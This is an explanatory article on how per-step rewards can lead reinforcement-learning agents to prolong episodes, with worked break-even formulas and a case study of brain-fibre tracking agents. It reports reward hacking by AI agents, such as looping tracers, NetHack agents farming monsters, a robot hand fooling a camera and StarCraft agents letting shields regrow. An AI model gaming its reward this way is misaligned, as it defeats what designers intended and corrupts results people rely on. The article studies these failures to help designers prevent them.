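# Per-step rewards and agents that prolong their episodes

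## Episodes, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained such programs to trace nerve fibres through brain scans, rewarding each step that ran along the fibre direction in the scan. They noted that a program may turn back inside the brain and loop around, because every further step brings more reward and reaching the end of the fibre stops the rewards.

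When reward builds up step by step, an agent can often earn more by putting off the end of a task than by completing it. Explaining when and why this happens requires a few standard definitions.

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard account, in which the two interact at a series of time steps. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One time step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. For the fibre tracer, the state is the scan signal around the tip of the path together with the last few directions it took, and the action is the direction of the next step. A time step need not be a fixed amount of clock time; in chess, it would be a move. The agent's policy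 gives the probability that it picks each action in each state, and training changes this policy.

An episode is one run of a task, from a starting state to an end, after which no more reward counts. Examples are a game of chess, a trip through a maze, or the tracing of one fibre. After each episode the environment resets, so how one episode ends does not affect how the next one starts.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and this sum is what training tries to raise. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

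G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the first action, n is the number of steps in the episode, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If an episode has three steps with a reward of +1 on each, the return is 3 with γ = 1 (no discounting), 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with γ = 0.9, and 1.75 with γ = 0.5. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends, since a reward of +1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent that could prolong the three-step episode indefinitely would therefore raise its return from 2.71 to 10 at γ = 0.9, but only from 1.75 to 2 at γ = 0.5.

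### Per-step and terminal reward

A per-step reward arrives at each time step, whether or not the agent completes the task. For example, researchers have trained robots to walk by rewarding them at each time step in proportion to their forward motion. A terminal reward arrives once, when the episode ends, and depends on how it ended. In chess, for example, an agent can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward before the game ends. A designer can also combine the two.

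*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning. An agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it lost the game as a result. More generally, the designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

This is good advice, but designers often cannot follow it. A beginner acts more or less at random and so almost never finishes a hard task. If all the reward comes at the end, nearly every early episode has a return of zero, and the learning algorithm cannot use those returns to rank one action above another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze full of monsters and traps and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect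 success, but success is so rare that rewarding it alone provides no usable signal. Designers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game score, which goes up whenever the player kills a monster, collects gold or descends a level.

Delayed rewards make learning difficult even when the agent eventually succeeds. In the video game Pokémon Red, an agent may perform tens of thousands of actions before it wins its first badge, and it is very hard to work out which of them helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. A reward on every step gives immediate feedback on each action, long before an untrained agent could finish a task.

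The drawback is that the agent now trains on a proxy for the real goal. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, making no progress towards the amulet.

### What counts after the end

Some tasks end and others go on indefinitely. The usual way to cover both with one formula is to treat the end of an episode as entry into an "absorbing state", which the agent cannot leave and where the reward on every step is zero. The rewards in the three-step episode above become +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the return is unchanged.

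The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from that point onwards, and by convention the terminal state has a value of zero. An agent therefore does better to continue if it can expect a return of +5 from doing so, and to stop if it can expect −5, whether or not the designer wants it to stop. Because ending has no value in itself, a designer who wants the agent to finish has to provide a terminal reward larger than the break-even bonus, the amount at which finishing now and delaying are worth the same.

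The convention also makes the sign of the rewards matter. If one route out of a maze takes three steps, another takes ten, and every step gives a reward of −1, the undiscounted returns are −3 and −10, so the short route has the higher return. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1 and the returns 3 and 10, so the long route now has the higher return, although the maze is unchanged. In a task that never ends, the same addition would not change which policy is best, because every policy would gain the same amount.

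De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, state as a general rule that adding a large enough constant to every reward in an episodic task makes it optimal to avoid the end, while subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to end as quickly as possible. Their correction is to continue the constant past the end, as though the agent were still collecting it in the absorbing state. In the maze, with a discount factor of 0.9, this means adding 20 to the final reward instead of 2, since 2 a step forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Both routes then gain exactly 20, so the short one still has the higher return.

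Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, studied how agents play video games with no reward from the game, only a reward for reaching situations they are bad at predicting. The end-of-episode signal can leak information about the real goal. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every time step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, because an agent stays alive by hitting the ball, and the ball breaks the bricks. If rewards are negative, an agent will try to end the episode as fast as it can. The researchers therefore removed the signal and let the return continue past each death, so that dying was just another transition. Their agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

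### Task endings and time limits

In the examples so far, an episode ends because of something in the task, such as the player dying or the robot leaving the maze. Designers also impose a time limit, which caps the number of steps regardless of what the agent has achieved. The limit keeps an agent from wandering in circles for ever, and frequent restarts expose it to a wider range of situations. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note on a software library of training tasks, calls an end that the task causes "termination" and one that comes from outside "truncation". Fibre tracking can involve both. In *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* (2026), an episode ends when the path leaves the tracking region or bends too sharply, but also when it exceeds 200 mm, a cap that works much like a time limit.

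The rule that nothing counts after the end should apply only to terminations. The reason lies in how most algorithms learn. They do not wait for the full return; they estimate the value of a state from the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, which is itself an estimate. This is called bootstrapping:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

When a balanced pole falls over, the next state is terminal and has a value of zero, so the target is just the reward. When time runs out with the pole still upright, the agent could have kept earning reward, so the target should also include the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the reward is +1, γ is 0.99 and the algorithm estimates the value of an upright pole at 80. The correct target at the time limit is then 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a fall will use a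 target of 1 and learn that a good position has almost no value.

Earlier versions of the library reported both kinds of ending through a single "done" signal, and most users made the mistake of treating them as identical. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a learning algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed that distinguishing time limits from true endings can make a large difference. They trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, bootstrapping whenever the time limit cut an episode short, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction as standard practice for algorithms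 that learn from stored experience.

The exception is when the time limit is part of the task, for example when the aim is to get as far as possible in a fixed time. Reaching the limit then counts as a termination, and the agent's input needs to include the time left. When Pardo and colleagues added this to the hopping robot's input, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall. Falling just before the end doesn't reduce its return, because rewards after that point don't count.

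### Tasks to prolong and tasks to finish

Pole balancing is the standard example of a task that suits a per-step reward. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In the version documented in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the episode terminates if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display, and a time limit cuts it off at 500 steps. The agent receives +1 on every step, so the return, without discounting, is the number of steps the episode lasts, up to 500. This reward fits the task because the goal is to keep the pole balanced, and the agent can only collect more reward by balancing it for longer.

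The same page describes an alternative reward of 0 on every step and −1 at failure. With discounting, this reward also favours longer episodes. At γ = 0.99, an episode that ends with a fall on step 10 has a return of about −0.91, and one that ends with a fall on step 400 has a return of about −0.02. Without discounting, both episodes have a return of −1, and the agent does better only if it survives to the time limit. The +1 reward is more informative because each extra step increases the return.

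In Mountain Car, another classic test problem, an under-powered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The episode ends when it gets there, and the usual reward is −1 per step. If a designer instead used the +1 per step from pole balancing, the best policy would be never to reach the top, because a car that idled in the valley until the time limit would have a higher return than any car that made the climb.

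The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human preferences, draws the same comparison. Mountain Car episodes end in success and pole-balancing episodes end in failure, so a constant negative reward is enough for an agent to solve the first task and a constant positive one is enough for the second. The rule for when an episode ends therefore contains a good deal of information about the goal, and a designer who picks a per-step reward without looking at that rule can easily get the sign wrong.

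A positive reward for success also does not guarantee that the agent will hurry. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise in which a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not encourage speed.

Fibre tracking is like the maze and car tasks, because a nerve fibre ends at a particular place and a good path stops there. But its reward for each aligned step suits a task like balancing the pole, where a longer episode is better.

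### Prolonging an episode as reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define it as poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, caused by optimising an imperfect proxy reward, on which the agent trains. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. A designer should therefore not expect to find a per-step reward that is safe against every policy. Whether a reward is safe in practice depends largely on which policies the agent is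 likely to discover in training.

Prolonging an episode is one form of reward hacking, but other forms don't involve time. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

They also describe a case much closer to the looping fibre tracer. In a set of team battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. Agents that could have eliminated Protoss units instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. This required no bug in the game, since an enemy left alive to restore its shields could yield more reward than a dead one.

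## When delaying the end earns more than finishing

Whether an agent earns more by finishing or by delaying depends on the bonus for finishing, the reward for each extra step and the discount factor. A few lines of algebra give the exact threshold between the two.

### The break-even bonus

Suppose an agent can finish now and receive a terminal reward B. It can also wait, in which case each extra step pays a positive amount c and the bonus stays available. Finishing now gives a return of B. Waiting one step gives c, followed by a bonus that has lost a little of its value, so the return is c + γB. Waiting is better when

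c + γB > B, or equivalently B < c/(1 − γ)

The amount c/(1 − γ) is the break-even bonus. It is also the return from collecting c on every step for ever.

The threshold is the same for a longer wait. Over k steps the agent collects c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and then a bonus worth γᵏB. Subtracting B, the return from finishing at once, leaves

gain from waiting k steps = (1 − γᵏ) × (c/(1 − γ) − B)

The term 1 − γᵏ is always positive and grows with k. So when B is below the break-even bonus, waiting any number of steps earns more than finishing now, longer waits earn more than shorter ones, and the best plan is never to finish. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 50, finishing now earns 50, waiting one step earns 50.5, waiting ten earns 54.8 and never finishing earns 100. With a bonus of 150, the same four choices earn 150, 149.5, 145.2 and 100.

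In some tasks the finishing step also pays c, for example when a fibre tracer's last step is as well aligned as the others. Finishing now then gives c + B, and the break-even bonus falls by c to γc/(1 − γ). For c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Discount factor | Finishing step pays only the bonus | Finishing step also pays c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

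A designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so that the agent plans further ahead, therefore needs a bonus ten times as large.

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity for spacecraft docking. In its simplest model, a craft earns R on every step that it hovers just outside the docking position, and entering that position ends the episode with no further reward. The craft loses γR/(1 − γ) in discounted future reward by entering, so it earns the most by hovering forever.

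When the reward varies from step to step, a designer can still find a large enough bonus. A problem set from Stanford's reinforcement learning course, *CS234*, proves that no policy can be worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward available on any step. Once the agent is in a position to finish, a bonus above that amount is worth more than any delay, including ones the designer has not thought of.

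An agent farther from the finish may need a larger bonus. Suppose the finish is 100 steps away along a route with no rewards, while staying put gives a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, discounting over those 100 steps reduces the bonus to 37% of its value, so the bonus has to exceed 273 instead of 100.

*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that learn to reach intermediate goals, warning that rewards that are always positive may encourage a policy not to terminate. It adds that with discounting, a larger reward at the subgoal than in nearby states favours getting there sooner. The subgoal's reward has to be much larger, though. At γ = 0.99, staying indefinitely in a neighbouring state that gives a reward of 1 per step is worth 100, so a subgoal reward of 5 is too small to make finishing the better choice.

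The size of the bonus can determine whether a task counts as episodic. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) calls a task episodic only if every optimal policy is certain to reach the end. By that definition, a maze with too small a bonus for escaping is not episodic, even though it has an exit.

### Without discounting

Designers often set the discount factor γ to 1 in tasks that have a natural end. Without discounting, an agent that waits k steps before finishing earns kc + B, where c is the reward per step and B is the bonus for finishing. If c is positive, this is more than B, so no finite bonus makes it best to finish promptly. For example, with c = 1 and a bonus of a million, waiting ten steps earns 1,000,010.

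A time limit keeps the return finite but does not remove the incentive to delay. With 500 steps left, the agent earns the most by waiting for 499 and finishing on the last. A large bonus helps only if waiting puts it at risk. For instance, if the agent must either finish now or give up the bonus, any B above 500c makes finishing now the better choice.

With no time limit, waiting one more step before finishing always increases the return, and an agent that never finishes has an infinite return. Infinite returns are also useless for ranking policies (Gao, 2021, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*). An agent that earned 2 on every step would have the same infinite return as one that earned 1.

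The lecture slides *Complex decisions* list four ways to avoid infinite totals: fix when the task ends, make sure that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, discount future rewards, or judge policies by their average reward per step. Averaging strengthens the incentive to delay. The reward is zero forever after an episode ends, so any policy that finishes has a long-run average of zero, however large the bonus for finishing, and ranks below any policy that keeps earning positive rewards.

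### When waiting is risky

So far the agent has been able to wait in complete safety. Suppose instead that each step of waiting pays c but carries a probability δ (delta) of an accident that ends the episode and forfeits the bonus. Whatever comes after the step now counts only if the agent survives, so γ(1 − δ) takes the place of γ:

break-even bonus = c/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The substitution works because discounting has the same effect on the expected return as a risk that the interaction ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ probability of ending at the next step. A γ of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a 10% chance of ending.

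With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an accident rate of 1% per step lowers the break-even bonus from 100 to about 50, while a rate of 0.1% lowers it only to 91. Without discounting, the formula reduces to c/δ, so a finite bonus can work again if it exceeds 100 at an accident rate of 1%, or 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

Agents usually get better at avoiding accidents as they train, which can make waiting earn more than finishing. With a bonus of 50 and γ = 0.99, a beginner that has an accident on 5% of its steps does better to finish, because its break-even bonus is about 17. Once its accident rate falls below about 1%, it does better to wait. A designer who tested the reward on a clumsy agent could conclude that the bonus was large enough and then see a more skilful agent stop finishing the task.

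A penalty for accidents makes waiting less attractive. If each accident also carries a penalty of L, the average value of a step of waiting falls from c to c − δL. With c = 1, an accident rate δ of 1% and a penalty L of 100, waiting is worth nothing on average, so any positive bonus for finishing makes finishing the better choice.

Finishing can also be risky, which makes delay more attractive. Arora and colleagues studied a training method that treats each breach of a safety rule as a chance that the episode ends, which reduces all later reward. A craft hovering at a distance avoids this risk, but one approaching the docking position can easily break the speed limit there. In a version of their model where a docked craft also receives a reward on every step, a termination chance of 0.3 per step makes hovering the better choice if its reward exceeds 2.3% of the docked reward.

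The same thing happened in their simulations of a small satellite. An agent trained with this method entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. Arora and colleagues then added a separate reward for each step spent within the docking tolerances and exempted it from the termination chance. The satellite then completed 79.4% of its dockings, but it breached the safety rules slightly more often.

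### Loops in which only some steps pay

An agent does not need a reward on every step to gain from delay. It needs only a route that returns to its starting point and pays something on the way. If one lap takes m steps and has a discounted reward of P, repeating it for ever is worth

P/(1 − γᵐ)

A ten-step loop with a single reward of 5 averages 0.5 a step. At γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 52.3 if the reward comes on the next step and 47.8 if the agent has just collected it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, give an approximate value of 50 for any loop that averages 0.5 a step at this discount factor. They call such loops "positive circuits" and study agents that learn from the approval of human trainers, who tend to give more positive than negative reward.

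When rewards are uneven, a short delay and an endless one no longer have the same threshold. In the ten-step loop, an agent that has just collected its 5 will leave for any bonus above 47.8. When the next 5 is only one step away, the agent will collect it first for any bonus B below 500, because 5 + 0.99B is then greater than B. With a bonus of 100, an agent in that position collects the 5 and then finishes.

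Knox and Stone observe that, without discounting, if any loop has a positive total reward, the best policy never reaches the goal, regardless of the reward for getting there. Some steps in the loop can even have negative rewards, as long as the positive ones outweigh them. Loops are also common, because the agent only has to be able to stay where it is or return to an earlier state. Rewards for net progress avoid the problem because their gains and losses cancel around a loop.

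With discounting, an agent can earn more by looping than by finishing, even if every step in the loop has a negative reward. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used a corridor of 60 squares in which the agent starts at one end and gets +1 at the other. Ordinary steps had a reward of −1, and the researchers wanted to mark every third square as a subgoal by giving it a milder penalty. They found that a reward of −0.7 worked for these squares with a discount factor of 0.95.

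A penalty of −0.6 would have been too mild. From the first subgoal, walking on to the goal would return about −16.4, while stepping off the subgoal and back on forever would return −16.1. Looping loses less reward than walking, and the goal is so far away that its reward adds almost nothing to the return.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The break-even calculation also explains why adding 2 to every reward in a maze can make the longer route the better one. Adding a constant b to every reward raises the return of an n-step episode by

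b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or nb without discounting

The increase depends only on the length of the episode. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best, but if lengths differ, policies gain different amounts and their ranking can change, as it did in the maze.

Adding even a small constant to every reward can make staying better than finishing. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.99. If b is added to every reward, an agent standing at the exit gets 1 + b for escaping and a discounted total of 100b for staying forever. Staying is better when b exceeds 0.0101, about a hundredth of the original reward for escaping.

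Designers can introduce such a shift by accident while trying to make learning easier. One common technique, reward centring, subtracts the average reward from every reward. When the average is positive, this gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. Continuing to subtract the average after the episode ends corrects this only with discounting, because otherwise the subtracted amounts add up to infinity. For undiscounted tasks, De Asis and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount only on the final step, so every policy that finishes loses the same amount, however long it takes.

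*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) concludes that adding the same constant to every reward is permissible only in tasks that never end, because in episodic tasks it changes the problem. That is slightly too strict, since the shift is also safe in a task that always lasts exactly 100 steps. Even when a shift doesn't change the best policy, it can make that policy harder to learn. The study cites experiments on two small continuing tasks in which the DQN algorithm performed poorly when all rewards were shifted by the same amount.

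Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, by contrast, never changes the agent's choice between c and B, because it scales both by the same factor.

### A worked example: the 4×3 grid world

A grid of four columns and three rows in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence shows how much the reward per step can change an agent's behaviour. A robot starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square from the left in the middle row. Every other open square gives the same reward, r, each time the robot is in it, and there is no discounting.

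The robot moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. If it tries to go up from the square to the left of the −1 exit, it therefore has a 10% chance of slipping into the exit.

Solving the equations for the best policy at each value of r gives the following ranges:

| Reward per step (r) | Best policy |
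|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | Take the nearest exit from every square, even if it is worth −1 |
| −1.6497 to −0.4526 | Head for the +1 exit from more and more squares, until only the corner below the −1 exit still leads into it |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | Take a shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk of slipping into the other one |
| −0.0850 to −0.0274 | From more and more of the bottom row, take the long way round by the left side |
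| −0.0274 to 0 | Take the long way round, and push against a wall if that reduces the risk of slipping into the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Published versions differ slightly. Both Gao and *Complex decisions* end the lowest range at −1.6284 and start the shortest-route range at −0.4278.

At the lowest values of r, the penalty for each step is so large that the robot does best to leave quickly, even through the −1 exit. From the start, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. If the robot never slipped, it would choose the −1 exit whenever the penalty per step was more than 2, because the +1 exit is worth 2 more and takes one more step. Slips make the longer route even longer on average, so the robot switches to the −1 exit at a smaller penalty, about 1.56 per step.

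The policy changes at sharp thresholds because the expected return of any fixed policy is linear in r. It equals the average reward at the exit plus r times the average number of steps. As r rises, policies that take more steps overtake policies that take fewer. *Making Complex Decisions*, the textbook chapter that introduces the grid, includes the proof of linearity as an exercise.

Two of these lines show how extra steps let the robot avoid the −1 exit. At r = −0.04, the textbook's standard value, the best policy has an expected return from the start of 0.973 + 6.68r. It takes 6.68 steps on average and ends in the −1 exit about 1.4% of the time. A more careful policy, in which the robot pushes against the central wall instead of going up past the −1 exit, has an expected return of 1 + 7.68r. It never ends in the −1 exit but takes one more step on average. The extra step is worth taking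 only if the penalty per step is below 0.0274, which is exactly where the table changes.

While r is negative, raising it makes the robot slower and more careful, but the robot still leaves. Once r is positive, every extra step adds to the return, so the robot does best never to leave. In most squares it can move in any direction. In the three squares next to an exit, only one direction is completely safe: left from the squares beside the two exits, and down from the corner below the −1 exit.

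In the programming tutorial *MDP*, Hahsler simulated the grid with a reward of r = −0.04 per step and capped each run at 100 moves because some policies never reach an exit. One randomly generated policy got stuck in all 1,000 runs and had a return of −4 each time, while the best policy averaged about 0.74. If the reward per step were +0.04 instead, the stuck policy would have a return of +4, and the policy that leaves by the good exit only about 1.2.

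Discounting moves the last threshold above zero. Staying forever is then worth r/(1 − γ), so the robot takes the +1 exit if this value is less than 1. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is a reward of 0.01 per step, one hundredth of the exit's value, which matches the break-even formula. The robot leaves if the reward is 0.005 per step, since staying is worth only 0.5, but it stays if the reward is 0.02.

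Sowerby and colleagues tested how often a random reward function would produce the intended behaviour on this grid. They drew about 10 million reward functions, giving each square its own reward between −1 and 1, and the intended policy was the best one under only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. The break-even bonus probably accounts for much of this. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying forever in a square with a reward above 0.05 is worth more than the largest possible reward for reaching the goal, and a randomly drawn reward exceeds 0.05 nearly half the time.

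## Brain-fibre tracking: longer paths that are anatomically wrong

Fibre tracking, or tractography, is a useful test of per-step rewards because researchers can compare the finished paths with known anatomy, at least on synthetic scans, and check whether a higher return means a better result.

### From a brain scan to a set of paths

About half of the brain is white matter, which consists of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between nerve cells. Axons run in bundles called tracts, and they start and end in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through brain tissue. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* explains that water moves mostly along the axons in white matter but spreads about equally in every direction in grey matter. Software uses the measurements to estimate the fibre directions in each voxel, a small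 cube of the scan one or two millimetres wide. The main directions are called peaks, and a voxel where bundles cross has several.

A tracking program starts at a seed point, takes a short step along the local fibre direction, and repeats this from each new point. The resulting chain of points is called a streamline. Tracking stops when the path leaves the white matter, bends too sharply or exceeds a maximum length. Surgeons use maps of these streamlines to plan operations around important tracts, so a path that does not exist in the patient's brain can mislead them.

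False paths are common because each step uses only local information. Fibres that cross and fibres that fan out can produce much the same signal in a voxel, so a program can follow a plausible direction at every step, switch bundles at a crossing and link two regions that are not connected.

Nobody knows the full layout of fibres in a living brain, so researchers use synthetic scans to grade tracking precisely. One such scan, ISMRM2015, was simulated from 25 bundles that researchers had separated by hand in data from real people. A grading program, the Tractometer, counts the streamlines that join the right pairs of regions (valid connections) and those that join the wrong ones (invalid connections). It also measures how much of the true bundles the streamlines cover (overlap) and how far they spill outside them (overreach).

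### A reward that grows with length

Earlier machine-learning programs learned to track by copying reference streamlines, which take experts a long time to prepare and vary from one expert to another. In 2021 a group at the Université de Sherbrooke in Canada introduced Track-to-Learn, a reinforcement-learning system that needs no references. It rewards each step as follows:

reward = |cos(angle to the nearest peak)| × cos(angle to the previous step)

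The first factor is highest when the step runs along a fibre, and the second when the path stays straight. The absolute value is needed because the diffusion signal is the same in both directions along a fibre. The reward is 1 for a perfectly aligned step, 0.97 for a step that is 10° off on both counts, and 0 for a step at right angles to every peak.

An agent that obeys the stopping rules almost never loses reward. The first factor is never negative, and if the path can bend at most 30° per step, the second is at least 0.87. Only a step that turns more than 90° earns a negative reward, and that step also ends the episode.

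The reward does not depend on where the streamline ends. Suppose steps are 0.75 mm long and earn 0.95 on average. A 60 mm streamline has an undiscounted return of 76 and a 120 mm streamline has 152, even if the second half of the longer one runs through the wrong bundle.

### Return and anatomical accuracy

Théberge and colleagues, whose group built Track-to-Learn, trained about 7,400 models to find out which parts of the system mattered. They compared nine learning algorithms and varied the starting points, the agent's input and the reward. The work took nearly 41,000 GPU hours.

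Return was an unreliable guide to anatomical accuracy. The two measures were somewhat related, since two versions of an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) had both the highest returns and the best accuracy scores. But the DDPG algorithm often had the third-highest return without ranking third in accuracy, and the TRPO algorithm performed well on the synthetic brain despite a low return when it started from the border between white and grey matter.

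The researchers blame the per-step reward, which favours longer streamlines even when they are not more plausible. They measured the mismatch in rankings but inferred its cause from the reward formula, and other differences between the algorithms could also have contributed. The inference is still convincing because nothing in the reward penalises a well-aligned detour.

The evidence for looping is weaker. Théberge and colleagues say only that agents "may" loop, and they credit the observation to the original Track-to-Learn paper. They did not count loops in their grading. They do describe how looping could increase an agent's total reward. The agent loses some reward while it turns across the fibres, then makes up the loss by following the same fibres back.

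A simple example shows when this would work. Suppose all the nearby fibres run in one direction and the tracer is two steps from the edge of the white matter. If it goes straight on, it earns 1 on each of two steps and the episode ends. If it turns by 30° a step, it needs six steps to face the other way, and these earn 0.75, 0.43, 0, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.87. After that it earns 1 a step on the way back. If the way back is long, the discounted returns are:

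| Discount factor | Go straight on and leave | Turn back and keep tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.41 |
| 0.85 | 1.85 | 4.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 17.5 |

Turning back becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.66. Track-to-Learn also stops a path when its total turning exceeds a threshold, which would cut some loops short, but the example leaves out this safeguard.

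For each agent, the researchers tried a range of discount factors and kept the settings that gave the most valid connections. Most of the selected values lay between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The researchers suggest that a low discount factor makes the brief loss during a turn large enough to deter looping. In the example, the loss would be large enough at the bottom of the selected range but not at the top.

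They did not test the suggestion directly, and the 2021 paper's results pointed the other way, with higher discount factors generally giving more valid connections. Those results came from a single algorithm, and the search did not include discount factors below 0.85. A low discount factor can also help for reasons unrelated to looping, for example because returns over a short horizon are easier to estimate.

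### Keeping away from the edge

A per-step reward can also affect where an agent goes within a bundle. Stepping outside the white matter ends the episode, so a path near the edge puts all later reward at risk. Théberge and colleagues mapped the density of their agents' streamlines and found it was low, and often zero, near the boundary. PFT, a conventional program, filled the white matter more evenly and had better overlap than the agents, but far more overreach.

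The researchers suggest that the threat of termination is the likely cause of the pattern measured in the density maps. Another of their experiments is at least compatible with this explanation. When they removed the white matter map from the agent's input, so that it no longer received the exact position of the edge, both overlap and overreach fell slightly. An agent that cannot locate the edge precisely can lower its risk of termination by staying further from it. Softening the stopping rule and checking whether the streamlines spread outwards would test the explanation directly, and the researchers list a softer rule among their ideas for future work.

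Looping and edge avoidance both occur because the agent earns more reward by staying in the episode. An agent that loops turns back from the exit and produces false paths, while one that avoids the edge keeps to the middle of the bundle, where an accidental exit is less likely, and misses true paths.

### Bonuses for length and for reaching grey matter

Théberge and colleagues also tried two additions to the reward. The first was a length bonus on every step, equal to a constant times the path's current length divided by the maximum length. They hoped it would reduce the number of broken streamlines, which stop before they reach grey matter.

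The length bonus gave no consistent benefit. With the constant at 5, the agent quickly reached a very high return, but valid connections and overlap got worse. A constant of 0.01 improved both on FiberCup, a small synthetic test scan, but not on the other scans. The researchers argue that the original reward already favours longer paths, so the bonus only makes the returns larger and harder to estimate.

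The second addition was a terminal reward for reaching grey matter, set at 1, 10 or 100. A reward of 1 brought no clear improvement. A reward of 10 increased valid connections on FiberCup and ISMRM2015 but reduced overlap. A reward of 100 reduced both valid connections and overlap, and that agent also had the lowest return in the experiment.

The break-even formula explains part of this pattern. If every step, including the last, earns a reward of 1, the break-even bonus is 1 at a discount factor of 0.5 and about 5.7 at 0.85. So for the discount factors most agents used, a bonus of 1 is at or below break-even and a bonus of 10 is above it.

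The formula does not explain the failure with a bonus of 100, because a larger bonus should make finishing even more attractive. The agent probably had trouble learning. SAC uses networks called critics to estimate future return, and the researchers found that larger bonuses increased the critics' errors during training. A reward that jumps from about 1 to 100 on a single step is hard to predict from local scan data. The useful range of bonuses therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower limit, and the break-even calculation gives only the lower one.

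Even at 10, this bonus has an obvious weakness, because the agent gets it for reaching any grey matter, including a region that the fibre does not connect to.

### TractOracle: scoring the whole path

In their 2024 paper *TractOracle*, Théberge, Descoteaux and Jodoin added a score for the whole streamline. They trained a neural network, the "oracle", on streamlines from conventional tracking programs that a grading tool had labelled plausible or implausible. The network takes a streamline's shape and returns a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. On ISMRM2015 it classified 97% of streamlines correctly.

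The agent still earns the original reward for alignment on every step, but it also receives a bonus of 10 if this score is at least 0.5 when tracking ends. Once a path has more than 20 steps, tracking stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5.

On ISMRM2015, the results were as follows:

| | Track-to-Learn | TractOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Valid connections | 66% | 88% |
| Invalid connections | 34% | 12% |
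| Overlap with true bundles | 54% | 48% |
| Overreach | 30% | 18% |
| True bundles found, out of 21 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| False bundles | 293 | 196 |

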